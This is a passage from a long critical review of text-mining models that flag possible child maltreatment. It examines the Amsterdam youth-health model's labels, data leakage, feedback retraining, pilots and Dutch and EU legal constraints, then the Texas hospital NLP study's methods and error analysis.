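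A small training set can also make predicted probabilities less accurate. The worst case in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* was a data set with only 34 positive cases, where undersampling left about 50 records for training. The predicted probabilities were off by about 40 percentage points on average, mostly because the training set was so small. The Amsterdam models had 650 files, which is far more than 50 but still not many for weighing hundreds of words.

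The usual remedy is to check the scores on children the model has not seen, in their natural proportions, and fit a curve from score to observed frequency. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* discusses a common version, which uses logistic regression to relate the original scores to the outcome. Fitting such a curve for Amsterdam would have meant setting aside some of the 332 labelled children used for testing.

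Even a properly calibrated score would give the chance that staff had ticked the box. To get the chance that they should have, one would have to divide by the labelling rate as well:

| Model's score | Chance of a tick | Chance that the child is positive, if labelling is random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 17–20% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 58–69% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 107–128% |

The last row is impossible. Elkan and Noto point out that, if labelling is random, the chance of carrying the label cannot exceed the labelling rate, since even a child who is certainly a positive case gets the label only at that rate. In Amsterdam, this limit corresponds to a raw score of about 0.86 to 0.89. A higher score for any child would be evidence that the scores are miscalibrated, that labelling is not random or that the service's estimate is too low. Amrit and colleagues do not report how many children scored above this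 limit.

Calibrated scores could also have been used to check the service's estimate that the labelling rate was 25% to 30%. Elkan and Noto estimate this rate by averaging the scores of labelled cases that were not used to train the model. That average is too low when positive and negative files overlap, as they surely do here, so it would have given only a minimum. A minimum of, say, 40% would still have ruled out the service's estimate.

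### The liaison officer's 29 files

The project tried once to check whether the label was correct. The service's liaison officer for child abuse reviewed a random selection of files in which the model and the box disagreed. Twenty were false positives, where the model had flagged the file but the box was empty, and nine were false negatives, where staff had ticked the box but the model had not flagged the file.

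| The officer's conclusion | Files | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive: staff should have registered presumed abuse | 13 of 20 | 65% | 43–82% |
| False positive: as above, or doubtful but she would have registered it | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| False negative: staff had wrongly presumed abuse | 4 of 9 | 44% | 19–73% |

The two false positives that she rejected were a child with autism and a child with a severe speech delay. Both conditions can easily lead to extra visits and longer notes, so the model may have been detecting general concern about a child.

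If the 13 files are representative and all the flagged children with a tick were correctly flagged, precision is 18.7% plus 65% of the remaining 81.3%, or about 72%. Counting the five doubtful cases raises it to 92%. The 72% estimate falls within the 62% to 75% range that follows from random labelling. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the labelling rate and the review come from the same service, and a sample of 20 files is compatible with a precision from 54% to 85%.

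The reviewer was also an insider: she writes the service's policy on registering abuse, checks her colleagues' work on the subject and had supplied the structured variables for the model. Her threshold for registering a suspicion may be lower than the average nurse's. The preprint does not mention blinding, and it describes the aim as seeing whether she agreed with the model. Nobody else judged the same files, so how much the result depends on her cannot be determined.

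The review's main limitation is that the officer saw no files of children whom neither the model nor the box had flagged. The whole birth year would include about 10,300 such children. If she had read all their files and judged that staff should have registered presumed abuse for one in 20 of them, that would add about 500 missed children, and the model's true recall would be about 78%. At one in ten, it would be about 66%. Without these files, the result of 18 out of 20 is also hard to judge, because she might have registered a suspicion for many of the unflagged children too.

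She also did not review the flagged children who already had a tick, so the number of wrong ticks is unknown. Her verdict on four of the nine false negatives suggests that there are some, which would violate an assumption of Elkan and Noto's method. Jain and colleagues have a version of their formula that allows for wrong labels. If four in nine of the labelled children whom the ensemble missed were wrongly labelled, and all other ticks were correct, about 6% of the labels would be wrong and the formula would give a corrected AUC slightly above 1, which is impossible. Nine files are too few to settle much, but this is one more sign that the labels do not fit the simple theory.

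Amrit and colleagues write that the review is "not relevant for validation" because one reviewer's verdict would not be statistically sound and the model already contains the judgement of around 500 professionals. The first reason is right, but the second is odd because those professionals' ticks are what is in doubt. In their conclusion, however, the researchers cite the "high degree of agreement" with the expert as part of the system's evaluation. The review's stated purpose was to win staff over, and it seems to have been more useful for that than as evidence.

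She concluded, without giving a figure, that in many cases staff had responded appropriately and had only failed to register the suspicion. This may be her most informative finding, because it means that for those children the model had found a gap in the records, and a professional already knew about the problem.

### Notes written after the suspicion

Suppose a nurse becomes worried about a baby at eight months and ticks the box. She asks the family to come back more often, writes longer notes for her colleagues, and suggests a parenting programme. By the child's fourth birthday, the file contains several years of text that exists partly because of her suspicion. Amrit and colleagues gave the model the notes from all four years, regardless of when staff had ticked the box. This allows leakage, in which a model can do well on such a file by detecting the response to a suspicion, even if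 the notes written before it contained no signs to detect.

The form has the same problem. The structured model used contacts under the Triple P parenting programme, care received in general and care received from the GGD. Any of these may come before a suspicion, since a family can ask for help with a difficult toddler without anyone presuming abuse. Staff may also have arranged them after a suspicion arose. The researchers counted them over the whole period, so the counts don't show which came first.

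The words are harder to assess. If a note mentions that a colleague has contacted the reporting centre, a model can easily link it to a ticked box, and tf-idf gives rare terms of this kind a high weight. Without a published list of the most predictive words, readers cannot tell whether those words were early signs, such as a mother's exhaustion, or the names of agencies.

The tests of note length and visit numbers provide some indirect evidence about timing. We can convert the test statistics into approximate AUCs if we assume that the two groups kept the same proportions each year.

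| Year of life | AUC from note length alone | AUC from number of visits alone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Third | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Note length separated the groups about as well in the first year as in the fourth. If only about a quarter of the labelled children had their box ticked by the end of the first year, as the researchers expected, many of the longer notes were written before the box was ticked. This is the best evidence in the preprint that the files contain early signs, but it is not strong, because a nurse may worry for a year before she ticks the box, and her notes may grow longer as soon as she starts to worry.

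The number of visits looks more like a response to suspicion. Its AUC rises until the third year, as one would expect if staff were calling suspected families back. The rise could also occur because routine visits are most frequent in the first year, so a single extra visit stands out more later. Even if the final models did not use the number of visits, they used the words written at those visits.

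Amrit and colleagues could have checked this directly, because every note and every entry in the table of ticks had a date. They could have removed everything written after a child's first tick and tested the model again.

The test also differs from clinical use because it used complete files. A nurse who sees a six-month-old has six months of notes, while the reported scores are for children with up to four years of notes. The preprint gives no results by age, so it is unclear how well the model works for babies.

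### Predicting abuse, detecting it and finding unregistered suspicions

Whether leakage matters depends on what the model is for. Paauw said it was meant to help with both detection and registration, which need different evidence.

**Finding unregistered suspicions** means identifying children whose files already give staff reason to register presumed abuse, although nobody has ticked the box. Notes written after a suspicion arose are legitimate evidence for this task, and probably the best available. The Amsterdam results support this use reasonably well. The model reproduced the ticks with an AUC of 0.914, and the liaison officer would have registered a suspicion in 18 of the 20 unticked files the model flagged. It is unknown how many such children the model misses.

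**Detecting abuse** means finding children who are being abused now, including those whom no professional suspects. The study offers almost no evidence on this, because the model learned from clinicians' suspicions and the officer judged it by reading the same clinicians' files. If a family hides abuse so well that nobody records anything unusual, the model, the box and the officer will all miss it. A model might still detect a pattern across many visits that each clinician had overlooked, but the researchers had no independent information about the children to show this.

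Predicting abuse means estimating the risk that a child will be abused in the future. The study did not test this, because the notes and the label came from the same four years.

Finding unregistered suspicions is modestly useful, because staff change and families move between clinics, and a nurse cannot act on a suspicion that her predecessor did not record. With better records, the service could also count the children its staff are worried about. But a warning is less useful to a nurse who has already acted on her suspicion than to one who had not noticed anything, and the published scores do not separate these two cases.

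### A study that would tell them apart

A better study would have the model predict later ticks using only the notes written up to a fixed age. For example, researchers could take all the children without a tick at their first birthday, give the model their notes up to that day, and check which of them received a tick between the ages of 15 months and four years. The three-month gap would reduce the effect of suspicions that staff already had but had not yet registered. The researchers could repeat the exercise at the second and third birthdays.

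Researchers should cut off every file at the same age. If they shortened only the labelled children's files, at the date of the tick, those files would contain fewer notes than the others, and the model could learn to recognise them by the number of notes alone. Even a common cut-off would not remove suspicions that staff had written about but not ticked. Readers who do not know the outcome could mark the first sign of suspicion in a sample of files. Researchers could then test the model on the text before that point.

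If the AUC stayed near 0.91, the notes would contain warning signs well before anyone registered a suspicion. If it fell to 0.70, most of the original performance would have come from notes written in response to suspicions. The model might still be good at finding records where the box should have been ticked, but it would not be an early warning system.

A test on children born in later years would show whether the model still works when staff and registration habits change. A test in another city would be more demanding, because the 142 columns for Amsterdam clinics would be useless there and "m" might not mean "mother" in the local shorthand. If performance held up for later births in Amsterdam but fell sharply elsewhere, the model would have learned how Amsterdam's staff write, and each service would need to train its own model.

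Researchers would also need an outcome from outside the youth health files to draw conclusions about abuse itself, such as a report to Veilig Thuis by a school or a hospital. These reports are also proxy labels and miss many abused children. But a teacher who makes a report has usually not read the nurse's notes, so if a model could predict the report from those notes, its predictions would reflect more than the nurse's own recording habits.

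Finally, at least two reviewers should repeat the file review without knowing whether the model flagged the child or whether the box was ticked. They should read files of both flagged and unflagged children, with and without a tick. The unflagged children without a tick need the largest sample, because there are so many of them. If about one in ten of these children should have had a tick, reviewers would need to read roughly 385 files to estimate that share to within three percentage points. In a birth year the size of Amsterdam's, one percentage point is about 100 of these children.

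## From the Amsterdam prototype to Dutch pilots

The Amsterdam researchers wanted doctors and nurses to use the model in their daily work, so they built it into software. Two Dutch pilots followed, along with plans for wider use, but there is little sign that those plans were carried out.

### A warning when the file closes

The youth health service, the researchers and the supplier of the service's record system chose the design together. When a doctor or nurse closes a child's file, the record system sends it to the model. The model uses the notes from every visit, including those just typed, and the structured variables. If it classifies the child as presumably abused, a pop-up warning appears. The warning is meant to prompt the professional to act and, if necessary, to tick the box for presumed abuse. By then the visit is usually over, so a nurse who wants to ask the parents something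 has to phone them or wait for the next appointment.

Professionals can also send feedback. Each prediction gets a record number, which links a professional's response to the file that the model scored. The model retrains at set intervals, for example every night, on both the original training data and the feedback. Amrit and colleagues hoped that this would gradually produce a training set with fewer wrong labels.

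It is unclear how far the software was put into use. The researchers call it a prototype, but they also write that they implemented it in the service's record system. They report wide acceptance among staff, but not how many warnings staff saw or how often staff responded to them. They list the long-term effects of automated identification as a topic for future research.

### What the model learns from its own warnings

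A nurse who sees a pop-up warning, rereads the file and ticks the box corrects a wrong label in the training data. But the warning appears only for children the model has flagged, so staff mostly correct those children's labels. A child the model misses remains in the training data as an example of a child without suspected abuse.

The Amsterdam birth year shows how misleading this can be. At the ensemble's published error rates, the model would flag about 572 of the 657 labelled children and 2,252 of the 12,513 unlabelled ones. Suppose staff agree with 65% of the warnings about unlabelled children, the share of such files in which the liaison officer clearly saw a missing registration. They would then register a suspicion for another 1,464 children, bringing the labelled total to 2,121, of whom the model would have flagged 2,036. Its measured recall would rise from 87% to 96%, although it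 had flagged the same children as before. If staff should also have registered a suspicion for 500 unlabelled children whom the model did not flag, true recall would be 78% both before and after the feedback.

The next version would train on these labels. If the old version worked badly at a clinic where staff write very short notes, it would flag few children there and receive few corrections. Each round of retraining would then reinforce the link between short notes and the absence of abuse.

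Dismissed warnings are also hard to interpret. A nurse may close the pop-up because the next family is waiting, or leave the box empty to protect the parents' trust. Amrit and colleagues suggest recording the professional's next action as feedback, but either response could then be counted as evidence that the warning was wrong. A false warning can also help produce another one, because the nurse may respond by writing a long note about a conversation with the mother, and that note will be part of the file when the model next scores it.

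One remedy would be to ask staff about a random sample of unflagged children too, and give those answers more weight in training to make up for the small sample. Two files a day would add up to about 500 in a working year. The published design includes neither such a sample nor a check on each retrained model before staff start using it, so with nightly retraining a nurse could be working with a version that nobody has evaluated.

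### How many warnings a day

In 2014, the service saw about 650 children under four on an average day, spread over 27 locations. With a base rate of 5%, a recall of 87% and a false positive rate of 18%, the daily load would be:

warnings that match a label = 650 × 0.05 × 0.87 ≈ 28

warnings that do not = 650 × 0.95 × 0.18 ≈ 111

That makes about 139 warnings a day, or roughly five per location. If each one took five minutes to check, staff would spend more than 11 hours a day on them in total.

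This calculation assumes that 5% of visits are by labelled children. The true share is probably higher, because labelled children visit more often. The calculation also uses error rates measured on complete four-year files. Many visits take place in the first year, when the files are much shorter, so the error rates for babies could be quite different.

Repeat visits matter even more because the model scores the whole file every time, so a child flagged in March will probably be flagged again in May. A nurse who has checked a family and found nothing wrong could see the same warning at the next ten visits. At the published error rates, the model would flag about 2,824 children in a birth year of Amsterdam's size. If the software warned only once per child, that would be about 11 warnings per working day instead of 139. Amrit and colleagues describe no rule for suppressing repeats, but one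 would probably reduce the workload more than any realistic improvement in the model.

The 28 matching warnings are also the least useful, because staff tick the box for those children anyway, sometimes before the warning appears. Any unregistered suspicions are among the other 111 warnings.

### The Amsterdam and Groningen pilots

Tim Paauw, who had built the model for his thesis, went on to work for the data company Ynformed and argued publicly for this use of records, in which he had an obvious interest. His undated opinion piece on Gemeente.nu, *Kindermishandeling slim signaleren met data het kan*, presented risk models as an alternative to compulsory reporting. He wrote that they would require hardly any training and would not restrict doctors' professional freedom, but the later plans included training for professionals.

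According to an undated article by Skipr, a Dutch health-care news site, which cites an announcement by the health ministry, NCJ and GGD Groningen planned to use text mining to look for signs of maltreatment in children's digital files. NCJ is the national knowledge centre for youth health care. Ynformed, GGD GHOR Nederland (the association of regional public health services) and the supplier of the record system were also involved. Pilots had already taken place in Amsterdam and Groningen.

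In the pilots, the developers trained an algorithm on old, anonymised files and then ran it on real ones. A liaison officer for child abuse reviewed the signals and judged about 80% of them correct. In the earlier Amsterdam review, the figure was 65%, or 90% with the doubtful files included.

Skipr does not give the number of files reviewed, so the precision of the figure is unknown. If the officer reviewed 20 signals, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 92%. With 200, it would run from about 74% to 85%. In either case, the review has the same limits as the earlier one, because it covers only flagged files and relies on an officer's reading of colleagues' notes.

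NCJ and GGD Groningen expected to find 2,500 additional missed suspicions a year. The figure is almost certainly national, because Groningen has only about 4,500 births a year. That is surprisingly few for the whole country, around 1.5% of the roughly 170,000 children born in the Netherlands each year. If 80% of the Amsterdam model's warnings about unlabelled children were right, the model would find about 1,800 missed suspicions in one Amsterdam birth year, or 14% of the children.

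The planners may have chosen a much higher threshold, expected few organisations to take part, or counted only suspicions that nobody had acted on. A higher threshold would make the tool much more manageable. At 80% precision, 2,500 correct signals would come with about 625 wrong ones, for a total of roughly a dozen signals per working day across the whole country. But the tool would then miss far more children than the Amsterdam model's recall of 87% suggests.

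The partners still had to work out how to pay for training the algorithm, make the data available securely and train staff. They also planned to study how professionals should discuss a signal with parents, and how parents would feel about a false signal based on the notes in their child's file. Talking with parents may be the hardest part to solve, because a pop-up does not make that conversation easier.

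### What became of the plans

As of October 2025, the tool was not in TNO's *JGZ Beslisondersteuning Wijzer* (2025), a guide to decision support in youth health care where one would expect to find it. The guide describes eight existing tools, including personalised growth charts and software that reads hip ultrasounds, but none that searches notes for signs of maltreatment.

An organisation could be using such a tool even though the guide does not list one. But NCJ and GGD GHOR, two of the partners in the announced project, helped to produce the guide, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a national rollout. The guide also includes a tool that lacked enough support to go into the record systems, so its compilers did not leave out every stalled project.

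Groningen's own documents support this. In March 2026, as part of a tender for a new record system, GGD Groningen described its existing system, which holds about 100,000 active files, and the improvements it wanted (*Bijlage 10A*, 2026). These include automatic warnings about vaccinations scheduled too early, but the document mentions no warning about child abuse, either existing or wanted. The tender's formal requirements could still include one.

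The same document describes a more basic problem. Staff cannot look back at earlier entries while recording a visit, so a nurse may miss a pattern across visits. Groningen wants to fix this, which would help with every child without producing any false alarms.

The pilots most likely did not lead to routine use. No published account explains why, but the guide describes several obstacles that would apply. Youth health organisations have tight budgets and use record systems with different database structures. Staff also record the same things differently, which is a particular problem for a model trained on one organisation's notes.

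In the guide's survey, 63% of professionals wanted to use decision support more, 11% did not and 26% were unsure. They considered it suitable for topics with clear measurements and cut-offs, such as height, weight and eyesight, but less suitable for child maltreatment because they thought it requires more interpretation and intuition. Some worried that advice contradicting their own reasoning would make them doubt themselves.

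Meanwhile, the sector had begun tackling poor registration directly. In parliamentary answers from the 2017–2018 session, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the government supported plans to add features of child maltreatment to the standard data set and to train staff in a common recording protocol. If these measures worked, they would fix the problem for which the Amsterdam model had the best evidence.

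Finding more suspicions is also of limited use if nobody has time to deal with them. Government figures available through 1848, a Dutch political information service, show that reports of child maltreatment to Veilig Thuis rose by 23% between 2019 and 2025. Over those years, the centres completed an average of 40% to 60% of their safety assessments late. In November 2026 Veilig Thuis urged the public to report suspicions sooner, while EenVandaag's *Veilig Thuis roept op kindermishandeling sneller aan te geven* (2026) described enormous waiting lists at the centres. An extra 2,500 suspicions would equal less than 4% of the reports made in 2025 even if every one led to a report, and youth health staff could handle many of them without reporting. The Amsterdam model would produce many more warnings and therefore add much more work.

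### Emergency checklists, questionnaires and SPARK

Screening for child abuse has been compulsory in Dutch emergency care since 2011, but the results are poor. Doctors use questionnaires to judge whether a child's injury might result from abuse. According to NL Times' *Child abuse screening doesn't work, hundreds of cases missed*, doctoral research by Maartje Schouten found that 92 of every 100 suspicions raised by the best-known questionnaire were unjustified, a precision of 8%. Elise van Putte, a professor of social paediatrics, reported that screening 55,000 children led to only nine reports to Veilig Thuis. Other people later reported 478 children from the same group.

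The screening would have found fewer than 2% of the reported children if those 478 had all been detectable at the time. That estimate is too harsh, because some of the abuse may have begun after the visit and some injuries may have been unrelated to abuse, but the gap is still very large. Van Putte wanted to abolish the compulsory screening and train staff better to recognise signs of abuse.

The 8% and 80% figures measure different things, so they do not show that text mining is ten times as precise as a checklist. The 80% comes from a liaison officer who judged only whether the files justified a suspicion. The base rates also differ, since about 0.9% of the screened children had a report to Veilig Thuis, while 5% of the Amsterdam children had a tick. At its published recall and false positive rate, the Amsterdam model would have a precision of only about 4% if 0.9% of children had the label.

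A questionnaire for parents of newborns provides a more useful comparison, because researchers checked it against later reports from outside the child's file. In *De predictieve validiteit van de Screeningsvragenlijst Stevig Ouderschap*, Van der Put, Bouwmeester-Landweer and colleagues (2018) followed 4,692 families for three years to see which were reported to Veilig Thuis. The questionnaire predicted these reports with an AUC of 0.70, while a youth health nurse's own judgement predicted them with an AUC of 0.59. Combining the two gave an AUC of 0.72, not significantly better than the questionnaire alone.

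Nobody has published a test of the Amsterdam model on the harder task of predicting later reports. Until someone does, there is no good reason to think it would do better than a short questionnaire.

Many youth health nurses use another structured method, SPARK, when a child is about 18 months old. The nurse and the parents go through a set of topics about the child's health, upbringing and home life, then discuss what help the family needs. NCJ's *Factsheet SPARK kindermishandeling* (2025) credits SPARK with identifying risks early and improving the conditions in which children grow up, but NCJ promotes the method, so its claims are not independent evidence. SPARK's clear advantage over a pop-up is that the parents take part in the assessment and hear the nurse's concerns directly. Its main weakness is that parents can hide what is happening at home, whereas a model could in principle detect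 a pattern in notes by several clinicians.

### Confidentiality and parents' access

Dutch law would allow a youth health service to use such a tool, but it would affect almost every part of the design. Medical confidentiality normally allows only the professionals directly involved in a child's care to see the file without consent. A pop-up for the child's own nurse fits this rule fairly easily. A liaison officer who reviews flagged files of children she does not treat needs a separate legal basis, as does a company that receives the notes to train a model.

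Professionals may break confidentiality to inform Veilig Thuis when this may be necessary to stop abuse or to investigate a reasonable suspicion. A warning alone would be a weak basis for doing so. Under JGZ-richtlijnen's professional guideline, *Richtlijn Kindermishandeling* (2024), staff should actively look for and ask about signs, risk factors and protective factors, then use the national reporting code as the framework for their next steps. A pop-up could prompt a nurse to begin the first of the code's five steps, mapping the signals, but the nurse would still have to identify them.

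Parents could find out about a warning through the digital file that youth health services must keep on each child. According to NCJ's *Juridische toolkit* (2026), a guide to privacy in youth health care, parents with custody fully represent a child under 12, after which the child shares in decisions. Parents can use the file to check the care professionals have given, and it can become evidence in legal proceedings. So if the record system stores a warning in the file, parents can normally ask to see it. A professional may refuse if showing it would be incompatible with good care, for example because it would endanger the child.

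This matters more as access becomes automatic. GGD Groningen wants its new online portal to be able to show parents the whole file. Without a separate rule for warnings, a parent could read about a suspicion at home before the nurse has raised it, and an abusive parent might then stop bringing the child to appointments.

### Data protection, medical devices and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, prohibits using health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers health care by professionals bound by a duty of confidentiality. It could cover scoring a child's file during care, but training a model on thousands of other children's files is a different purpose and needs its own justification. The service would also have to assess the privacy risks beforehand, because it would process sensitive data about children on a large scale.

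Amrit and colleagues write that their software transferred and stored data only in anonymous form, but the service could trace each code in the research data back to a child. Under the GDPR, such data are pseudonymised and remain personal data for an organisation that holds the key. Free-text notes can also identify a family through details such as an unusual illness or a parent's job.

The GDPR also gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A pop-up that a nurse can ignore is not such a decision. But in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply if a service required staff to report every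 flagged child, or if staff did so in practice without looking further.

Whether the tool is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. The EU's definition covers software for diagnosing or predicting disease, and for diagnosing injuries but not predicting them. Software intended to detect physical abuse could therefore qualify, because it would help to explain an injury. Software that only gives a reminder that a file may lack a registration probably would not. The hip ultrasound software in the TNO guide is a much clearer case, and in October 2025 it was still awaiting the certification that devices need before sale.

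The answer also affects whether the tool counts as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, the category of permitted systems with the strictest requirements. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public services and triaging emergency patients, but nothing on it clearly covers a warning to a youth health nurse. However, AI that is a medical device also counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is usual for software that informs diagnosis. As of December 2026, the requirements for such products do not yet apply. The Act originally set their start date as August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as August 2028.

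If the tool counted as high-risk, the Amsterdam design would need to change. The Act requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Nightly retraining on feedback mostly from flagged children would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

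## The Texas hospital model: notes written before the abuse specialists arrive

The Amsterdam model used notes that staff had written after they began to suspect abuse, so leakage may explain part of its high scores. Researchers in Houston and at Harvard tried to avoid this problem in *A natural language processing and deep learning approach to identify child abuse* (Annapragada, Donaruma-Kwoh and colleagues, 2021). They collected the records of children seen by a Texas hospital's child abuse team, deleted everything from the team's first entry onwards, and trained models to predict whether the team would conclude that someone had physically abused the child.

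Unlike large referral hospitals, smaller ones can rarely afford a team of this kind. The researchers hoped a program could help staff elsewhere decide which children to refer.

### Children already under suspicion

The team investigated 1,123 children referred between January 2015 and May 2019 by hospital departments, social workers, community paediatricians and the county's child protection services. The researchers left out 49 children with fewer than two notes before the cut-off, 167 whom the team could not classify, 30 whose notes ran to more than 100,000 words and one whose file was corrupted. These exclusions should leave 876 records, but the researchers ended up with 867. The team had judged 478 of these children, or 55%, to be victims of physical abuse.

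This label is much better than a ticked box because specialists looked into every case. But it is still a judgement, and the specialists could presumably read the same notes that were given to the model. Part of the model's success may come from predicting how specialists respond to their colleagues' notes.

Leaving out the 167 unclassified children makes the task easier. They were about one in six of the children with enough notes, and probably among the hardest to judge. A hospital using the model could not know in advance which children the specialists would be unable to classify.

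The files also differ greatly from those in Amsterdam. The median file had about 6,200 words, ten times the Amsterdam average, but in half the cases the notes covered 15 days or less. Many of the files must be mostly about the injury or illness that led to the referral, rather than ordinary family life. Only eight of the 867 children were over five.

### What the cut-off removes and what it leaves

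The cut-off removes the specialists' reports and everything that followed from them, so the model could not base its predictions on the specialists' conclusions. This is an improvement on the Amsterdam study.

However, the cut-off comes when the specialists arrive, and suspicion usually starts earlier. Before anyone from the abuse team sees the child, an emergency doctor may write that the father's story does not fit the fracture, and a social worker may phone child protection services. All of this stays in the file. Since somebody had suspected abuse in every case, the two groups can be separated only by how strong the suspicion was.

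The model's most influential words suggest that this happened. For each child in the test set, Annapragada and colleagues calculated how much a slight change in each word's weight would change the score, then counted which words most often ranked among the top 50. "CPS" (child protection services) stood out only in the files of children judged abused. The researchers consider it promising that the model relied on clearly relevant words. But "CPS" in a note often means that someone has already called the agency, or that the agency sent the child to the hospital, so a model that relies on it is partly detecting suspicions that other people already had.

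The words "weight" and "kg" also stood out only in the abused children's files. They could reflect poor growth, or just very young patients, whose drug doses staff calculate by weight. The word "no" was influential in both groups, which the researchers attributed to its ability to reverse meaning. But a bag-of-words model cannot use it that way, because it ignores word order. The standard English stop-word list that the researchers used also contains "no", so the word would normally have been removed. They may have kept it deliberately, as the Amsterdam researchers kept *niet* and *geen*.

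The researchers do not report retraining the model without "CPS" and similar words, which would have been a simple check for leakage. If accuracy had barely changed, the concern about leakage would be much weaker.

### Words, phrases and embeddings

Annapragada and colleagues compared three ways of turning the notes into numbers. They used the numbers from each as input to a multi-layer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network that passes weighted sums of its inputs through several layers.

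| Input to the network | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words with tf-idf | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 88 phrases chosen by a physician | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Word embeddings from Wikipedia | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Word embeddings from adult intensive-care notes | 0.66 | 0.65 |

A model that called every child abused would have an accuracy of 0.55, so the embeddings added only about 11 percentage points.

A physician from the abuse team chose the 88 phrases, such as "rib fracture". For each phrase, the program entered 1 if it appeared in the file and suggested abuse, 0 if it appeared and suggested the opposite, and −1 if it was missing. The researchers gave missing phrases a separate value because doctors seldom write down what they did not find, so a file that never mentions a rib fracture is weak evidence that the ribs are intact.

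The phrase "history domestic violence" affected the model's accuracy far more than the others. When the researchers disabled it, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.70 in the best of their ten test groups and from 0.70 to 0.65 in the worst. Each group had about 87 children, so in the best group the model classified about ten fewer children correctly without the phrase. Domestic violence is a well-documented risk factor for child abuse, but the researchers acknowledge that phrases about a family's circumstances can also introduce social bias into the model.

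Word embeddings, usually a strong technique, did worst. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar numbers. A model can then treat "bruise" and "contusion" as related even if only one of them appeared in its training data. The numbers have to be learned from a large body of text, and the researchers had no such collection of notes on injured children. They used one embedding built from Wikipedia and built another from adult intensive-care notes, but these covered only 51% and 46% of the words in the children's files. The remaining words got random numbers, unrelated to their meaning.

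The researchers blame this poor coverage, and they are probably at least partly right. But they also tried only four network designs with each embedding, compared with eight for the other two methods, and 867 files is not many for learning from long sequences of words. The result is a reason to avoid embeddings trained on the wrong kind of text, but it is weak evidence against embeddings in general.

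### Picking the best of ten runs

The accuracy of 0.90 overestimates what a new model of this type would achieve, because of how the researchers selected the runs they reported. They divided the children into ten groups, trained on nine at a time and tested on the tenth. A neural network starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. The researchers therefore trained each network ten times per split. For each split, they kept only the run with the highest accuracy on the test children, then averaged those ten accuracies. They also used test accuracy to choose among the eight network designs.

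A test set is supposed to show how well a model works on children whose records were not used to build it. If researchers also use it to choose the best of ten runs, part of that run's score is luck. Suppose the runs' scores have a standard deviation of two percentage points, which is fewer than two children in a test group of 87. The best run will then score about three points above the average, even if no run is really better than another. A hospital that trained the model once could not expect to match that score.

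*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this effect for random forests on 1,965 data sets. Reporting the best of ten runs raised the AUC by 0.016 on average, and by 0.045 in a related experiment. The effect is therefore not always negligible, though neither figure applies directly to the Texas networks.

Choosing a good run is legitimate in itself. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) advises researchers who want the best possible model to tune its random starting point like any other setting, but on separate data. Annapragada and colleagues set aside a tenth of each training set to decide when to stop training, and they could have used the same data to pick the run. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of the same problem in computer vision, recommends reporting the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over many runs. The Texas researchers chart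 the accuracy of all ten runs in each split, but their headline figures come from the best runs.

The selection matters most for the comparison with logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each word a single weight and adds up the results. With a bag of words, logistic regression was only one percentage point less accurate than the neural network. Ordinary logistic regression has one best solution, so running it ten times produces the same model each time. The neural network therefore had ten attempts at each test while logistic regression effectively had one, which could easily account for the difference.

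The researchers put more weight on the AUC, where the neural network led by five points, or ten with the physician's phrases. Those gaps are harder to dismiss, especially since the researchers picked the runs for accuracy, not AUC, so the network may well rank children somewhat better. But at the threshold the researchers used, a hospital would hardly notice the difference, and its staff could read a logistic regression's word weights directly.

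### Twenty-five errors

Annapragada and colleagues asked an expert physician to review 25 randomly chosen cases that the bag-of-words model had got wrong. Six were abused children whom the model had missed. All six were under seven months old and had very few notes. This is worrying because doctors might most want a second opinion on babies, who cannot say what happened to them, and because about 70% of the American children who die of maltreatment are under three.

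The other 19 were false positives, which the researchers sorted into three groups:

- The team had found neglect but not physical abuse.
- The notes before the cut-off did not explain how the injury had happened.
- The child had several injuries, and the team needed more information before it could account for all of them.

The children in the neglect group count as errors only because the label is limited to physical abuse. A clinician would probably want them flagged. The researchers do not give the number in each group, so readers cannot recalculate the false positive rate with the neglect group excluded. They argue that clinicians would also have found the other false positives hard to judge. That is plausible, but it would mean that the model struggles in the cases where a clinician needs help.

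A hospital could treat scores near the middle of the scale as uncertain, which would flag many of the model's errors but miss those with scores near 0 or 1. The scores of wrongly classified children were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1, and with an even spread about 40% of the errors would have scores below 0.2 or above 0.8, which indicate high confidence.

The paper's best-known figure, a false positive rate of 8%, is also uncertain because the test group was small. That rate and the recall of 0.94 come from the best model, which the researchers tested on about 87 children. The published percentages are consistent with a test group of 48 abused and 39 other children, with three errors in each group. If those counts are right, the false positive rate is three out of 39, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 20%.

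The 25 reviewed errors must have come from several models, since the best one made only about six. At an average accuracy of 0.90, the ten winning models together made about 88 errors. If 19 in 25 of those were false positives, the models wrongly flagged about 67 of the 389 children the team had cleared, or 17%. Allowing for the small sample, the range is about 13% to 20%. The same calculation gives a recall of about 96%. This rough estimate suggests that the typical Texas model raised false alarms about twice as often as the best one.

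### Notes from adult intensive care

The researchers also ran their models on records that could not involve child abuse, so any flag would be a false positive. They used the records of 4,611 adult patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, choosing files of 5,000 to 7,000 words to match the length of the children's. The bag-of-words model flagged 3,740 of them (81%), and the phrase model flagged 3,210 (70%).

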